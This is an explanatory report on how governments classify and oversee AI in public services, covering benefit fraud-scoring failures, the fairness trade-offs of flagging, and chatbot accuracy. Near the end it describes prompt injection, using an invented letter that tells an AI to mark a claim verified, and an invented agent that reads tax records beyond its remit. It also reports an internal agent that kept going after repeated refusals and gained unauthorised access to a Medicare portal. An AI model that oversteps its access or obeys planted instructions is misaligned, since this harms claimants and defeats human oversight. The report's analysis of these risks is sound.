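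The provider, normally the company or public body that developed the system, can still claim an exemption for a minor task. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. No exemption is available if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or behaviour. Customs software that rates a shipment's risk from its route and contents does not count as profiling, because it evaluates goods.

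A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register it in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the documents, but nobody has to approve the exemption first.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, say that a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding a person to check its output. In one of the Commission's examples, software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and passes them to a caseworker is high-risk even though the caseworker decides whether there was fraud, because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A US agency could more easily argue that the caseworker's findings, rather than the flag, were the principal basis for its decision.

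The draft is more lenient with AI assistants. A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk, but one that only looks up facts, such as the claimant's age, can be exempt. A tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on health benefits can also be exempt, as long as the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports as well.

That last condition is hard to rely on, because departments buy summarising tools so that staff can read less. The tool saves little time if caseworkers go back to the reports, but if they don't, they could decide the claim from a summary that omits a diagnosis.

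The rules differ widely on translation. The Commission would exempt software that translates benefit applications because it considers translation necessary but not decisive. Vought presumes translation to be high-impact when it directly informs an agency's decision. The American view seems safer here, because a caseworker who cannot read the original is unlikely to notice a mistake.

None of the EU's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

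If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits office that installs a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before these duties take effect. Other offices could also start using the same unchanged model during that time.

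The July law also reduced the information that providers must register when they exempt their own systems. Legislators kept the registration requirement, which they called crucial for public accountability.

### What US agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

So far, agencies have had to meet only the American rules. FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had prepared for the 3 April 2026 deadline and compared their replies with their published AI inventories.

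The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast examinations. The completed fields do not show how good the tests were. The department took four other uses out of deployment, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage. This is how the stop rule should work, assuming that staff really did stop using them.

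The Department of Labor reported full compliance and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. Its updated inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses, which had been in a pilot, and its entries for the other two had no information about appeals.

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact AI use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that it was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. Both are among the minimum practices, so NASA should have stopped the use or had a waiver for it.

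The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor posted an updated inventory. The public therefore had no update on some of the most coercive AI in the federal government, including Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph a person and check their identity by matching their face or other biometric data against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this did not excuse missing a deadline everyone had known about.

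The Department of Energy reclassified two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, from high-impact to not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system. These three uses then no longer had to follow any of the minimum practices. The EPA still had one deployed high-impact use, which had not yet met all the requirements.

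### Why agencies relabel

In the US, agencies must follow seven practices for any AI use labelled high-impact, or stop the use. A use that falls just short of the label requires none of them. An official who has run out of time can test the system, switch it off, seek a waiver or reconsider the label, and reconsidering the label is often the least work.

Relabelling a system as not high-impact is easier than getting a waiver. For a waiver, the agency has to argue that a safeguard would be harmful or would obstruct critical operations, and then renew that argument each year. To relabel a system, it only has to conclude that the output is not a principal basis for a serious decision. Few agencies reported using waivers in April 2026, but this is weak evidence that they were applying the safeguards, since they had an easier way to avoid them. FedScoop found one waiver at Los Alamos National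 Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool, even though the tool was not labelled high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

The officials who choose the label also have a stake in the result. Vought encourages agencies to make the people accountable for a service's success responsible for accepting risk. These officials know the service well, but they will also have to explain the delay if the tool is switched off. The chief AI officer, who can overrule them, must both promote the use of AI and police it.

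The April changes may still have been right. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant that mostly drafts emails and summarises documents, so at a research laboratory it is unlikely to be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. The same may be true of the records system if it only sorts files. The footnote in Vought's memorandum covers cases like these, and officials often review an old list closely only when they face a deadline.

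When an agency labels too many systems high-impact, reviewers spend time on tools like email assistants that they could have spent on software that decides benefit claims. Staff who see the label on harmless tools may also come to treat the required practices as a formality. An agency that corrects its labels can make the rules work better for the people most at risk.

Outsiders need the agency's reasons to tell whether a changed label is a correction or an evasion. To be convincing, the agency would have to explain what staff do with the tool, what else they rely on when making decisions, and what has changed since it first chose the stricter label. The Department of Energy did not respond to FedScoop, and the Environmental Protection Agency said only in general terms that it was confirming the status of its uses and applying the necessary oversight. On that evidence, the Copilot change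 looks reasonable, but the records system is harder to judge.

Canada makes this kind of change easier to examine because the department publishes its assessment. Because Canada uses four levels, a system just below a threshold usually keeps some safeguards. The EU gives providers less room to argue, since the Commission wants them to read the exemptions narrowly and profiling always counts as high-risk. But it lets vendors exempt their own products, even though a vendor may know little about how a benefits office will use them.

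All three approaches would probably place few requirements on the first version of the invented benefits system, which checks forms for missing documents. They would normally place strict ones on the last version, which rules on disability claims from medical records, apart from the quirk in Canada's deduction. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify because their use can change without anyone altering the software. Vought treats a significant change of purpose as a reason to reassess a system, but the agency has to notice the change first. An agency that classifies Copilot only when it buys the licence can easily miss a caseworker who later starts asking the assistant whether a claimant qualifies.

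## How systems that score and flag people go wrong

American and European officials both treat software that looks for benefit fraud as risky, with good reason. Australia, the Netherlands and the state of Michigan all used automated checks to pursue large numbers of people who owed little or nothing. The causes differed, so a safeguard that would have caught the problem in one place might have missed it in another.

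### From old records to a letter

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. An advance is a loan for new claimants who can't wait for their first payment. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the department trains a model on past claims, and the model scores each new request for the likelihood of fraud or error. If the score is above a threshold, the department pauses the payment while a caseworker asks for evidence and decides. The department then adds the result to the data it uses to improve the model.

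Problems can start with the records. At one of the department's service centres, auditors saw that staff could enter an address in several formats, which makes it harder to match two records of the same claimant.

Each past case also carries a label, such as "fraudulent" or "correct", which the model learns to predict. The label is an official's conclusion, which can be wrong. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, objects in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that the department sometimes blames claimants for misreporting income from another benefit when the department's own records show that income. A model trained on labels like these could learn to flag people for the department's mistakes.

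Labels also exist only for cases that somebody checked. If investigators mostly visited one neighbourhood, most of the known fraud will be there, and a model trained on their files will send them back. The British department partly guards against this by also sending caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model scored as low-risk. Caseworkers don't see the score or know which requests the model flagged, which is sensible given the experiments in which officials followed algorithmic advice too readily.

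The model itself can use information it shouldn't. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to pick childcare allowance applications for closer checks, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The country's data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory. The model was only part of the scandal, because investigators also pursued parents through the childcare agencies they used. The tax authority ruined families by reclaiming a whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

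In Michigan, much of the harm came from the way the state contacted people. Between 2013 and 2015, its unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS make fraud findings without a human decision. When a claimant's account didn't match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the person didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find fraud, and the agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

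### How many flagged people are at fault?

The threshold decides how many people get such a letter. Suppose an agency handles 1,000,000 claims and wrongly pays 1% of them. If its software catches 90% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the correct ones, it flags 9,000 wrong claims and 49,500 correct ones.

The software flags 9,000 of the 10,000 wrong claims. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 correct claims, which is 49,500. Of the 58,500 flagged claims, only about 15% are wrong. The share of all claims that are wrong, called the base rate, is so low that even a small error rate on correct claims produces far more false flags than true ones.

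The same result follows from a short formula:

true flags ÷ false flags = (share wrong ÷ share correct) × (catch rate ÷ false-flag rate)

Here that is (1 ÷ 99) × (90 ÷ 5), or about 0.18, which means two true flags for every eleven false ones.

Officials can raise the threshold so that the software flags only the most suspicious claims. The table uses the same million claims. The middle row is the example above, and the catch rates and false-flag rates in the other rows are invented.

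| Threshold | Wrong claims caught | Correct claims flagged | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 9,500 | 99,000 | 9% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 990 | 80% |

At the high threshold, the system flags 39,600 fewer honest claimants than at the middle one, but misses 2,000 more wrong claims. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to people who are flagged. A one-day delay is different from a home visit, and statistics can't settle how many delays are as bad as one visit.

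The base rate matters just as much. If 20% of the claims were wrong, the middle threshold would produce 180,000 true flags and 40,000 false ones, so 82% of flags would be right. A vendor's impressive result at an agency with a lot of fraud may therefore not carry over to an agency with less.

Agencies often don't know their base rate. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) overpaid 8.5% of Universal Credit spending in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office, but that is a share of money, not of claims. In an earlier random sample of Universal Credit cases, the department found something incorrect in 24%, counting errors as small as 10p. But Peter Schofield, its most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that it has no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests for advances.

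### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not machine learning, to apply a bad calculation. Better training data or a different threshold would not have fixed the scheme.

Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the Department of Human Services compared these reports with income data from the tax office. The tax data covered a whole year, so the robodebt scheme divided the total evenly among the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported, the scheme treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

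A hypothetical student has no income for 13 fortnights, then finishes her course and earns A$1,600 a fortnight for the other 13 of the year. She claims benefit only while studying. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300.

Her income for the year is A$20,800, which averages A$800 a fortnight. At that income her benefit would have been only A$250. The calculation therefore produces a debt of A$3,250, from a supposed overpayment of A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was studying, even though she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

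Robodebt's income averaging gave the right answer for someone who earned the same amount all year. A trial on people with steady jobs might therefore have shown no errors, but many people on benefits don't have steady jobs. Students were especially exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. People also had to disprove the scheme's estimate themselves, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

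From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme going for almost three more years. The federal court ruled the scheme's use of income averaging unlawful in 2019. The next year, the government settled a class action and reduced all averaging-based debts to zero.

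Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. The scheme has cost the government more than the debts it tried to collect. The total passed A$2.4 billion after a court approved another settlement in June 2026, as reported in SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

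People wrote all of Robodebt's rules, so a similar American scheme would escape Vought's safeguards today, while Canada's directive would probably cover it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these failures. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It also gave its code and documents to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and ran tests for the journalists on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports published the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

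The city chose a type of model that people can inspect. The model scored each application using 15 facts about it, none of which was explicitly the applicant's gender or ethnic background, and sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home.

The training data, which came from past investigations, was weaker than the design. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, while staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such a sample can easily predict too many problems.

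Lighthouse Reports compared the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the share of flags that were wrong. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

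It then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the City of Amsterdam changed how much each training case counted. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else among cases labelled as worth investigating, and did the reverse among the remaining cases. This removed much of the gap on the test data. The city wrote in its public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than a member of staff.

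Neither claim held up in the pilot, which ran on real applications from June to August 2023. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city also investigated more people, but the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. It shelved the project in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Because the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, the city had no ordinary decisions from the same months to compare it with. A comparison would have been useful because the old process had its own biases, such as wrongly investigating women more often than men.

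Amsterdam's case may be less of a failure than it looks, because the city found the fault within three months and stopped. Australia carried on with Robodebt for years despite far stronger warnings.

### Why no model is fair on every measure

Amsterdam had to choose a measure because it could not satisfy them all. An example with two invented groups shows why. Each group makes 100 claims, and for both groups the software catches 80% of wrong claims and mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones. The only difference is that 50 of group A's claims are wrong, compared with 10 of group B's.

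| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Correct claims flagged | 5 | 9 |
| Share of the group flagged | 45% | 17% |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 11% | 53% |

A flag is usually right in group A but more often wrong than right in group B. This happens even though an honest person has the same 10% chance of being flagged in either group, which seems fair.

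Suppose officials manage to cut group B's mistaken flags from nine to one without missing any more wrong claims. Now one flag in nine is mistaken in each group. But honest people in group A still have a 10% chance of being flagged, compared with about 1% in group B. Flagging the same share of each group doesn't help either. If officials flag 45 people in group B to match group A, at least 35 of them will have done nothing wrong.

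Even if the software has the same catch rate and false-flag rate for both groups, the ratio of true to false flags depends on each group's base rate of incorrect claims. The ratios can match only if the base rates match or the software never flags a correct claim, and all real fraud models flag some correct claims.

A model with better data can make fewer mistakes in both groups and narrow several gaps between them at once, but it can't close all the gaps while the groups' base rates differ. Lighthouse Reports overstates this trade-off when it argues that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

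Officials therefore have to decide which kind of unfairness matters most, and the answer depends on what a flag does. If a flag can lead investigators to search someone's bank account, it makes sense to look first at how many innocent people in each group are searched. If a caseworker treats the flag as evidence, it should be equally reliable for every group. A data team can calculate the consequences of each option, but elected politicians should make the choice and tell the public what they chose.

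They should also ask where the base rates come from. Group A's claims may look worse only because investigators have always checked that group more closely or recorded its mistakes more harshly. If so, equalising the reliability of flags would build that bias into the new system, and the system would still look fair by that measure.

### What the British fairness analyses found

The Department for Work and Pensions has tested its advances model in several rounds. Early results became public through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The results showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department said it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

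The Department for Work and Pensions published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), in July 2025, covering April 2024 to March 2025. For each group, the department calculated how likely the model was to refer a request to a caseworker and how likely the caseworker was to reject a referred request. A rejection counts as a correct referral. A figure of 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group.

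| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The worst result in the table is for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were much less likely to be right. For claimants aged 66 and over, the ratio was 49 to 1, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The department accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older people and promised to retrain it.

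The nationality result shows that two measures of fairness can conflict in a live system. Referrals were about as likely to be correct for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so the model was fair by that measure. But it referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so the share of the whole group wrongly flagged, which is Amsterdam's measure, was also more than twice as high for them.

The department judged the result for couples too leniently. It called the result good because both figures were below 1, meaning that the model referred couples less often than single claimants and that those referrals were less often correct. But the model referred couples only 17% less often, while a referral of a single claimant was about four times as likely to be correct. Checking only whether both figures are on the same side of 1 misses this gap.

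The analysis also covers only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the department's optional equality questions for it to test the others. These figures therefore don't show whether the model is fair to disabled people or ethnic minorities.

In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model without taking action. It had seen confidential information showing that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, according to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). That rules out the Dutch mistake, but the model could still flag some nationalities too often. Amsterdam's first model didn't use ethnic background, yet it flagged people with a non-Western nationality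 too often, because other facts about a person can act as proxies for ethnic background.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* also reports disparities in analyses of the department's pilot tools, and calls on it to stop using any model with unexplained bias. The department responds to demands for openness by saying that details would help fraudsters. That is a fair reason to keep the inputs secret, but a poor one for withholding how many honest people each model stops. The ratios published in 2025 don't show that number.

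### Where scoring has helped

The advances model's referrals were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample, so the department would have to check almost three times as many people at random to find the same number of frauds. Honest claimants benefit because fewer of them are checked. The median delay for those the model wrongly refers is one day, but they also have to find extra evidence, and a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take.

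The savings are small, however. Schofield put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. The department paid out £800 million in advances in 2024-25, and it can't say what the model costs to run. Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud. Estimated losses on advances fell from £20-85 million in 2021-22 to £0-60 million in 2024-25, but those ranges overlap, and the model was only one of several controls.

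The department's Targeted Case Review, a simpler system, has saved more. It uses ordinary rules and some random selection to choose existing Universal Credit claims for staff to check in full. The National Audit Office found that by March 2025 it had saved an estimated £581 million and cost about £358 million. Staff can also find during a review that the department has been paying someone too little.

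Even so, only 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect. Roughly 740,000 of that year's 924,000 reviews found no error. Claimants usually had two weeks to send evidence, and the department could suspend the benefit of anyone who missed the deadline.

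## How chatbots, assistants and agents go wrong in public services

The scoring systems in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands billed people for money they did not owe. Most of the evidence on language models comes from tests in which reporters and auditors asked a chatbot questions and found wrong answers. Those tests do not show how many people acted on the answers or how much harm this did them. Agents have a shorter record in government, but in June 2026 one broke into a public system without permission.

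### Why a capable model gets local rules wrong

Very little of the text a language model learns from is about any one city's rules. If someone asks whether a shop can refuse cash, the model may say yes, which is right in many other places but has been wrong in New York since 2020, when the city passed a law against refusing cash. Laws also change after a model's training ends, so the minimum wage in its training text may be out of date when an employer asks about it.

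Chatbots can also go wrong on unusual cases. Benefit and tax rules are full of exceptions, and people often leave out the fact that triggers one because they don't know it matters. An experienced adviser would ask about it, but a chatbot may simply answer the question as typed. Its answer can be just as fluent and definite when it is wrong. A new clerk who isn't sure will often hesitate or fetch a colleague, which at least warns the person at the counter.

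Better models make fewer of these mistakes, but they improve unevenly. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which describes AI capabilities as "jagged". Leading systems do very well in difficult fields but still fail at some tasks that look simpler, such as certain kinds of counting. Xavier concludes that governments can't treat an excellent benchmark score as evidence that a system will be reliable in an institution.

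Developers can fix part of the problem by giving the model the rules when it answers. Software searches an official website for passages that match the question, then gives them to the model with an instruction to rely only on them. When an official corrects the web page, later answers can change without anyone retraining the model. But the search can return the wrong page, the page can be out of date, and the model can repeat the general rule and leave out the exception.

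### What happened to MyCity

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023, and two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in 2024. Besides giving illegal advice about tips, the chatbot suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). It also said businesses could refuse cash, and it could not state the minimum wage.

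New York City had anticipated this kind of danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, told a panel about an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer on refunds had led to a lawsuit, and said, "That can't happen to government." The same article quotes Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the city's chatbot with Kim's office, describing a team that always asked how to "get to yes". Malhotra said concerns were something to work through but not a reason to slow down.

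Officials kept the chatbot running after the errors became public. They improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer, and warned users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible" in NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. The warning was also of little use to shopkeepers, who had presumably come to the city's website to learn what the law required.

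It is unclear what testing the city did before the launch. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) says the office supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers, or how often. A useful test would have started with the rules business owners ask about most and had the agencies that enforce those rules write the correct answers.

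The auditors ran their own tests in 2025. When they asked how a business should dispose of its trash, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. It gave nothing useful on summer programmes for a "kid 5 year old" but plenty for a "5 year old kid", and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors pointed out that this could disadvantage people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

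The office said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. It calculated that figure by dividing the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts it had recorded, which was smaller than the number of questions people asked. The New York City Comptroller recalculated the rate using all the questions and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. For example, if people asked 1,000 questions in a week, the office recorded 900 of them, and the chatbot answered 860 accurately, the office's method would give 96% and the Comptroller's 86%.

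The two sides also disagreed about complaints. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 of them rated an answer, and 50 of those ratings were negative. That is 71% of the ratings, or about 2% of all questions, which is close to the figure the office preferred. Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating and satisfied users may have been misled without knowing it.

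Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Eric Adams as mayor, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and identified it as a place to save money. By 4 February 2026 the city had taken it down and was directing visitors to its ordinary website. Building the chatbot's foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The tests show that the chatbot gave illegal advice, but not whether any landlord or employer followed it.

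### How accurate is a newer chatbot?

The British government has been much more careful with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the guidance on its main website. Work began in 2023. The team released the chatbot in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, to watch how people used it, and launched it more widely in May, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

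The team evaluates Chat on six criteria, according to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), including groundedness, which means an answer strictly follows the text the software retrieved. Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics by March 2026.

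The share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%, which is strong evidence that a government chatbot can improve a great deal in a few years. The team credits its own data scientists as well as better underlying models, so a department that only bought a newer model might not see the same gain.

When ten per cent of answers fall short, a national service still gives many people inadequate answers. The app had 563,000 registered users when the government opened Chat to all of them, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. If a tenth of them asked one question each, more than 5,600 would get an answer that fell short.

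Chat also declines some questions that it is meant to cover. In the pilots, it answered 88% of suitable questions, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. If the 90% accuracy rate applies only to the questions Chat answered, then out of 100 suitable questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 no answer. Getting no answer is usually safer than getting a faulty one, because the person knows to look elsewhere.

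An answer can be inaccurate because it leaves something out, even if nothing in it is made up. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reported case in which Chat left out a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. The Government Digital Service has said that answers outside its accuracy measure were often partly correct. This is reassuring about made-up facts but less so about tax and benefits, where a threshold can decide whether a person owes anything. A groundedness check could miss such an omission because every sentence in the answer may still match the official text.

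In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) independently tested Chat with common tax questions, including who has to file a tax return and who is exempt from keeping digital tax records. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports mixed results. In Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the group concludes that Chat can help by pointing people to the right guidance but that its accuracy may still be limited.

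User ratings are a poor substitute for tests like these, because people who ask about a rule usually don't know it and so are bad judges of whether an answer is right. The share of people who found the tool useful rose only slightly, from nearly 70% for the 2023 prototype to 73% for the app in the later survey, while accuracy rose 14 points. The comparison is rough because different people answered the two surveys.

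Chat is supposed to direct people to guidance, not give advice. But in testing, participants said its answers helped them decide what to do next, and some said it saved them a call to a department. The government hopes Chat will reduce demand on helplines, so it has to expect people to act on the answers, regardless of the small print.

The recalculated figure for MyCity is similar to the British one, but this does not show that the two chatbots are equally good, because different teams marked different questions by different standards. Neither figure includes a comparison with human advisers, who also make mistakes. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time could be an improvement for someone who can't get through to a helpline, but worse for someone who would otherwise have spoken to a good adviser.

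### Staff and the tools they choose for themselves

Officials use the same kind of model to draft letters, summarise files and look up rules. The output has similar faults, which tests in Ontario also found in AI-written medical notes. Here an official is supposed to catch them before they reach the public, but *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) warns that civil servants may accept AI output without examining it critically.

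Staff can also cause harm by what they type into AI tools. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 Ontario officials visited about 400 AI websites from the government's network. Microsoft Defender, a security tool, rates each site from zero to ten, and 244 of them scored five or lower. The Auditor General of Ontario counted these as unsafe or unsecured. Officials who paste a citizen's health details into such a site may be giving them to a company that keeps the data and trains its models on it.

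Since October 2024, all Ontario government staff had been able to use a safer option, Microsoft Copilot Chat, under an agreement that keeps their data in Canada and prevents other organisations from accessing it. Yet Copilot Chat accounted for only about 6% of officials' use of generative AI websites from April to August 2025. It can also lose its data protection if someone opens it in Chrome or Firefox without signing in to a government account.

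The ministry in charge tracked this usage but set no target and did not analyse why it was so low. Staff may have found the other tools better or not understood the difference. Only 1,800 of the province's 55,000 officials had taken its optional course on responsible use of AI.

The audit found a risk of exposure but did not report a confirmed leak. That is only mildly reassuring, because the ministry could see which sites staff visited but had no controls to monitor whether they uploaded personal information. The ministry was also slow to act on a known problem. The federal and British Columbia governments blocked one AI website over privacy and security concerns in February 2025. Ontario warned its staff about the site that month but didn't block it until March.

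The auditor recommended that the ministry block unsafe sites and make sure all staff take the training, and the ministry agreed. Blocking makes sense for sites with poor security, but an official with a deadline may switch to a personal phone, where the ministry can't monitor what they do. The ministry would probably do better to find out what staff use the unapproved tools for and offer a secure tool that does the same things.

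Ontario is probably not unusual. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 UpGuard survey in which more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. The survey was not specific to government, and UpGuard sells security products, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

Their explanation for the problem is more useful than the survey. An employee can start using a new tool in minutes, while a policy takes months or years. Front-line use of AI also falls outside the formal duties of the IT, security, legal and procurement teams, so no unit is accountable when something goes wrong. The argument is conceptual and still needs testing in real departments, but it fits what happened in Britain in 2023, when the Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive data into AI tools that many of them were already using.

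### What agents add

An agent can take actions as well as answer questions, so it can go further than the person who set the task intended. For example, a benefits agent told to complete overdue case files might find one without an income figure and look it up in tax records that the caseworker has no right to consult. It could do this without the caseworker asking, because the software gave it access to those records.

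Agents can also take instructions from the wrong source. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it can't always distinguish them. If an applicant uploads a letter with a hidden line telling any AI system to mark the claim as verified, an agent that reads the letter might do so. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Public bodies are especially exposed to it because they have to read what members of the public send them.

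Both examples are invented, and the risks they illustrate are inferred from how agents work, not from recorded harm to claimants. Departments can reduce these risks by giving an agent only the access its task requires and by having a person approve any step that is hard to undo. But approvals take time, and a department that bought the agent to save time will be tempted to remove them.

It can also be hard to tell who made a decision. Rystrøm and colleagues ask whether responsibility should lie with the official who relied on an output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it. Agents make this question harder. If an agent takes 20 steps to close a case, a caseworker may have approved only the goal and the final letter, and the mistake may be in step seven. Unless the agency records each step, a claimant who appeals may never learn why the claim failed.

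### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. The model was working as an agent, without some of the safeguards in the company's public models. It carried on after repeated refusals and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no part in setting the agent's task.

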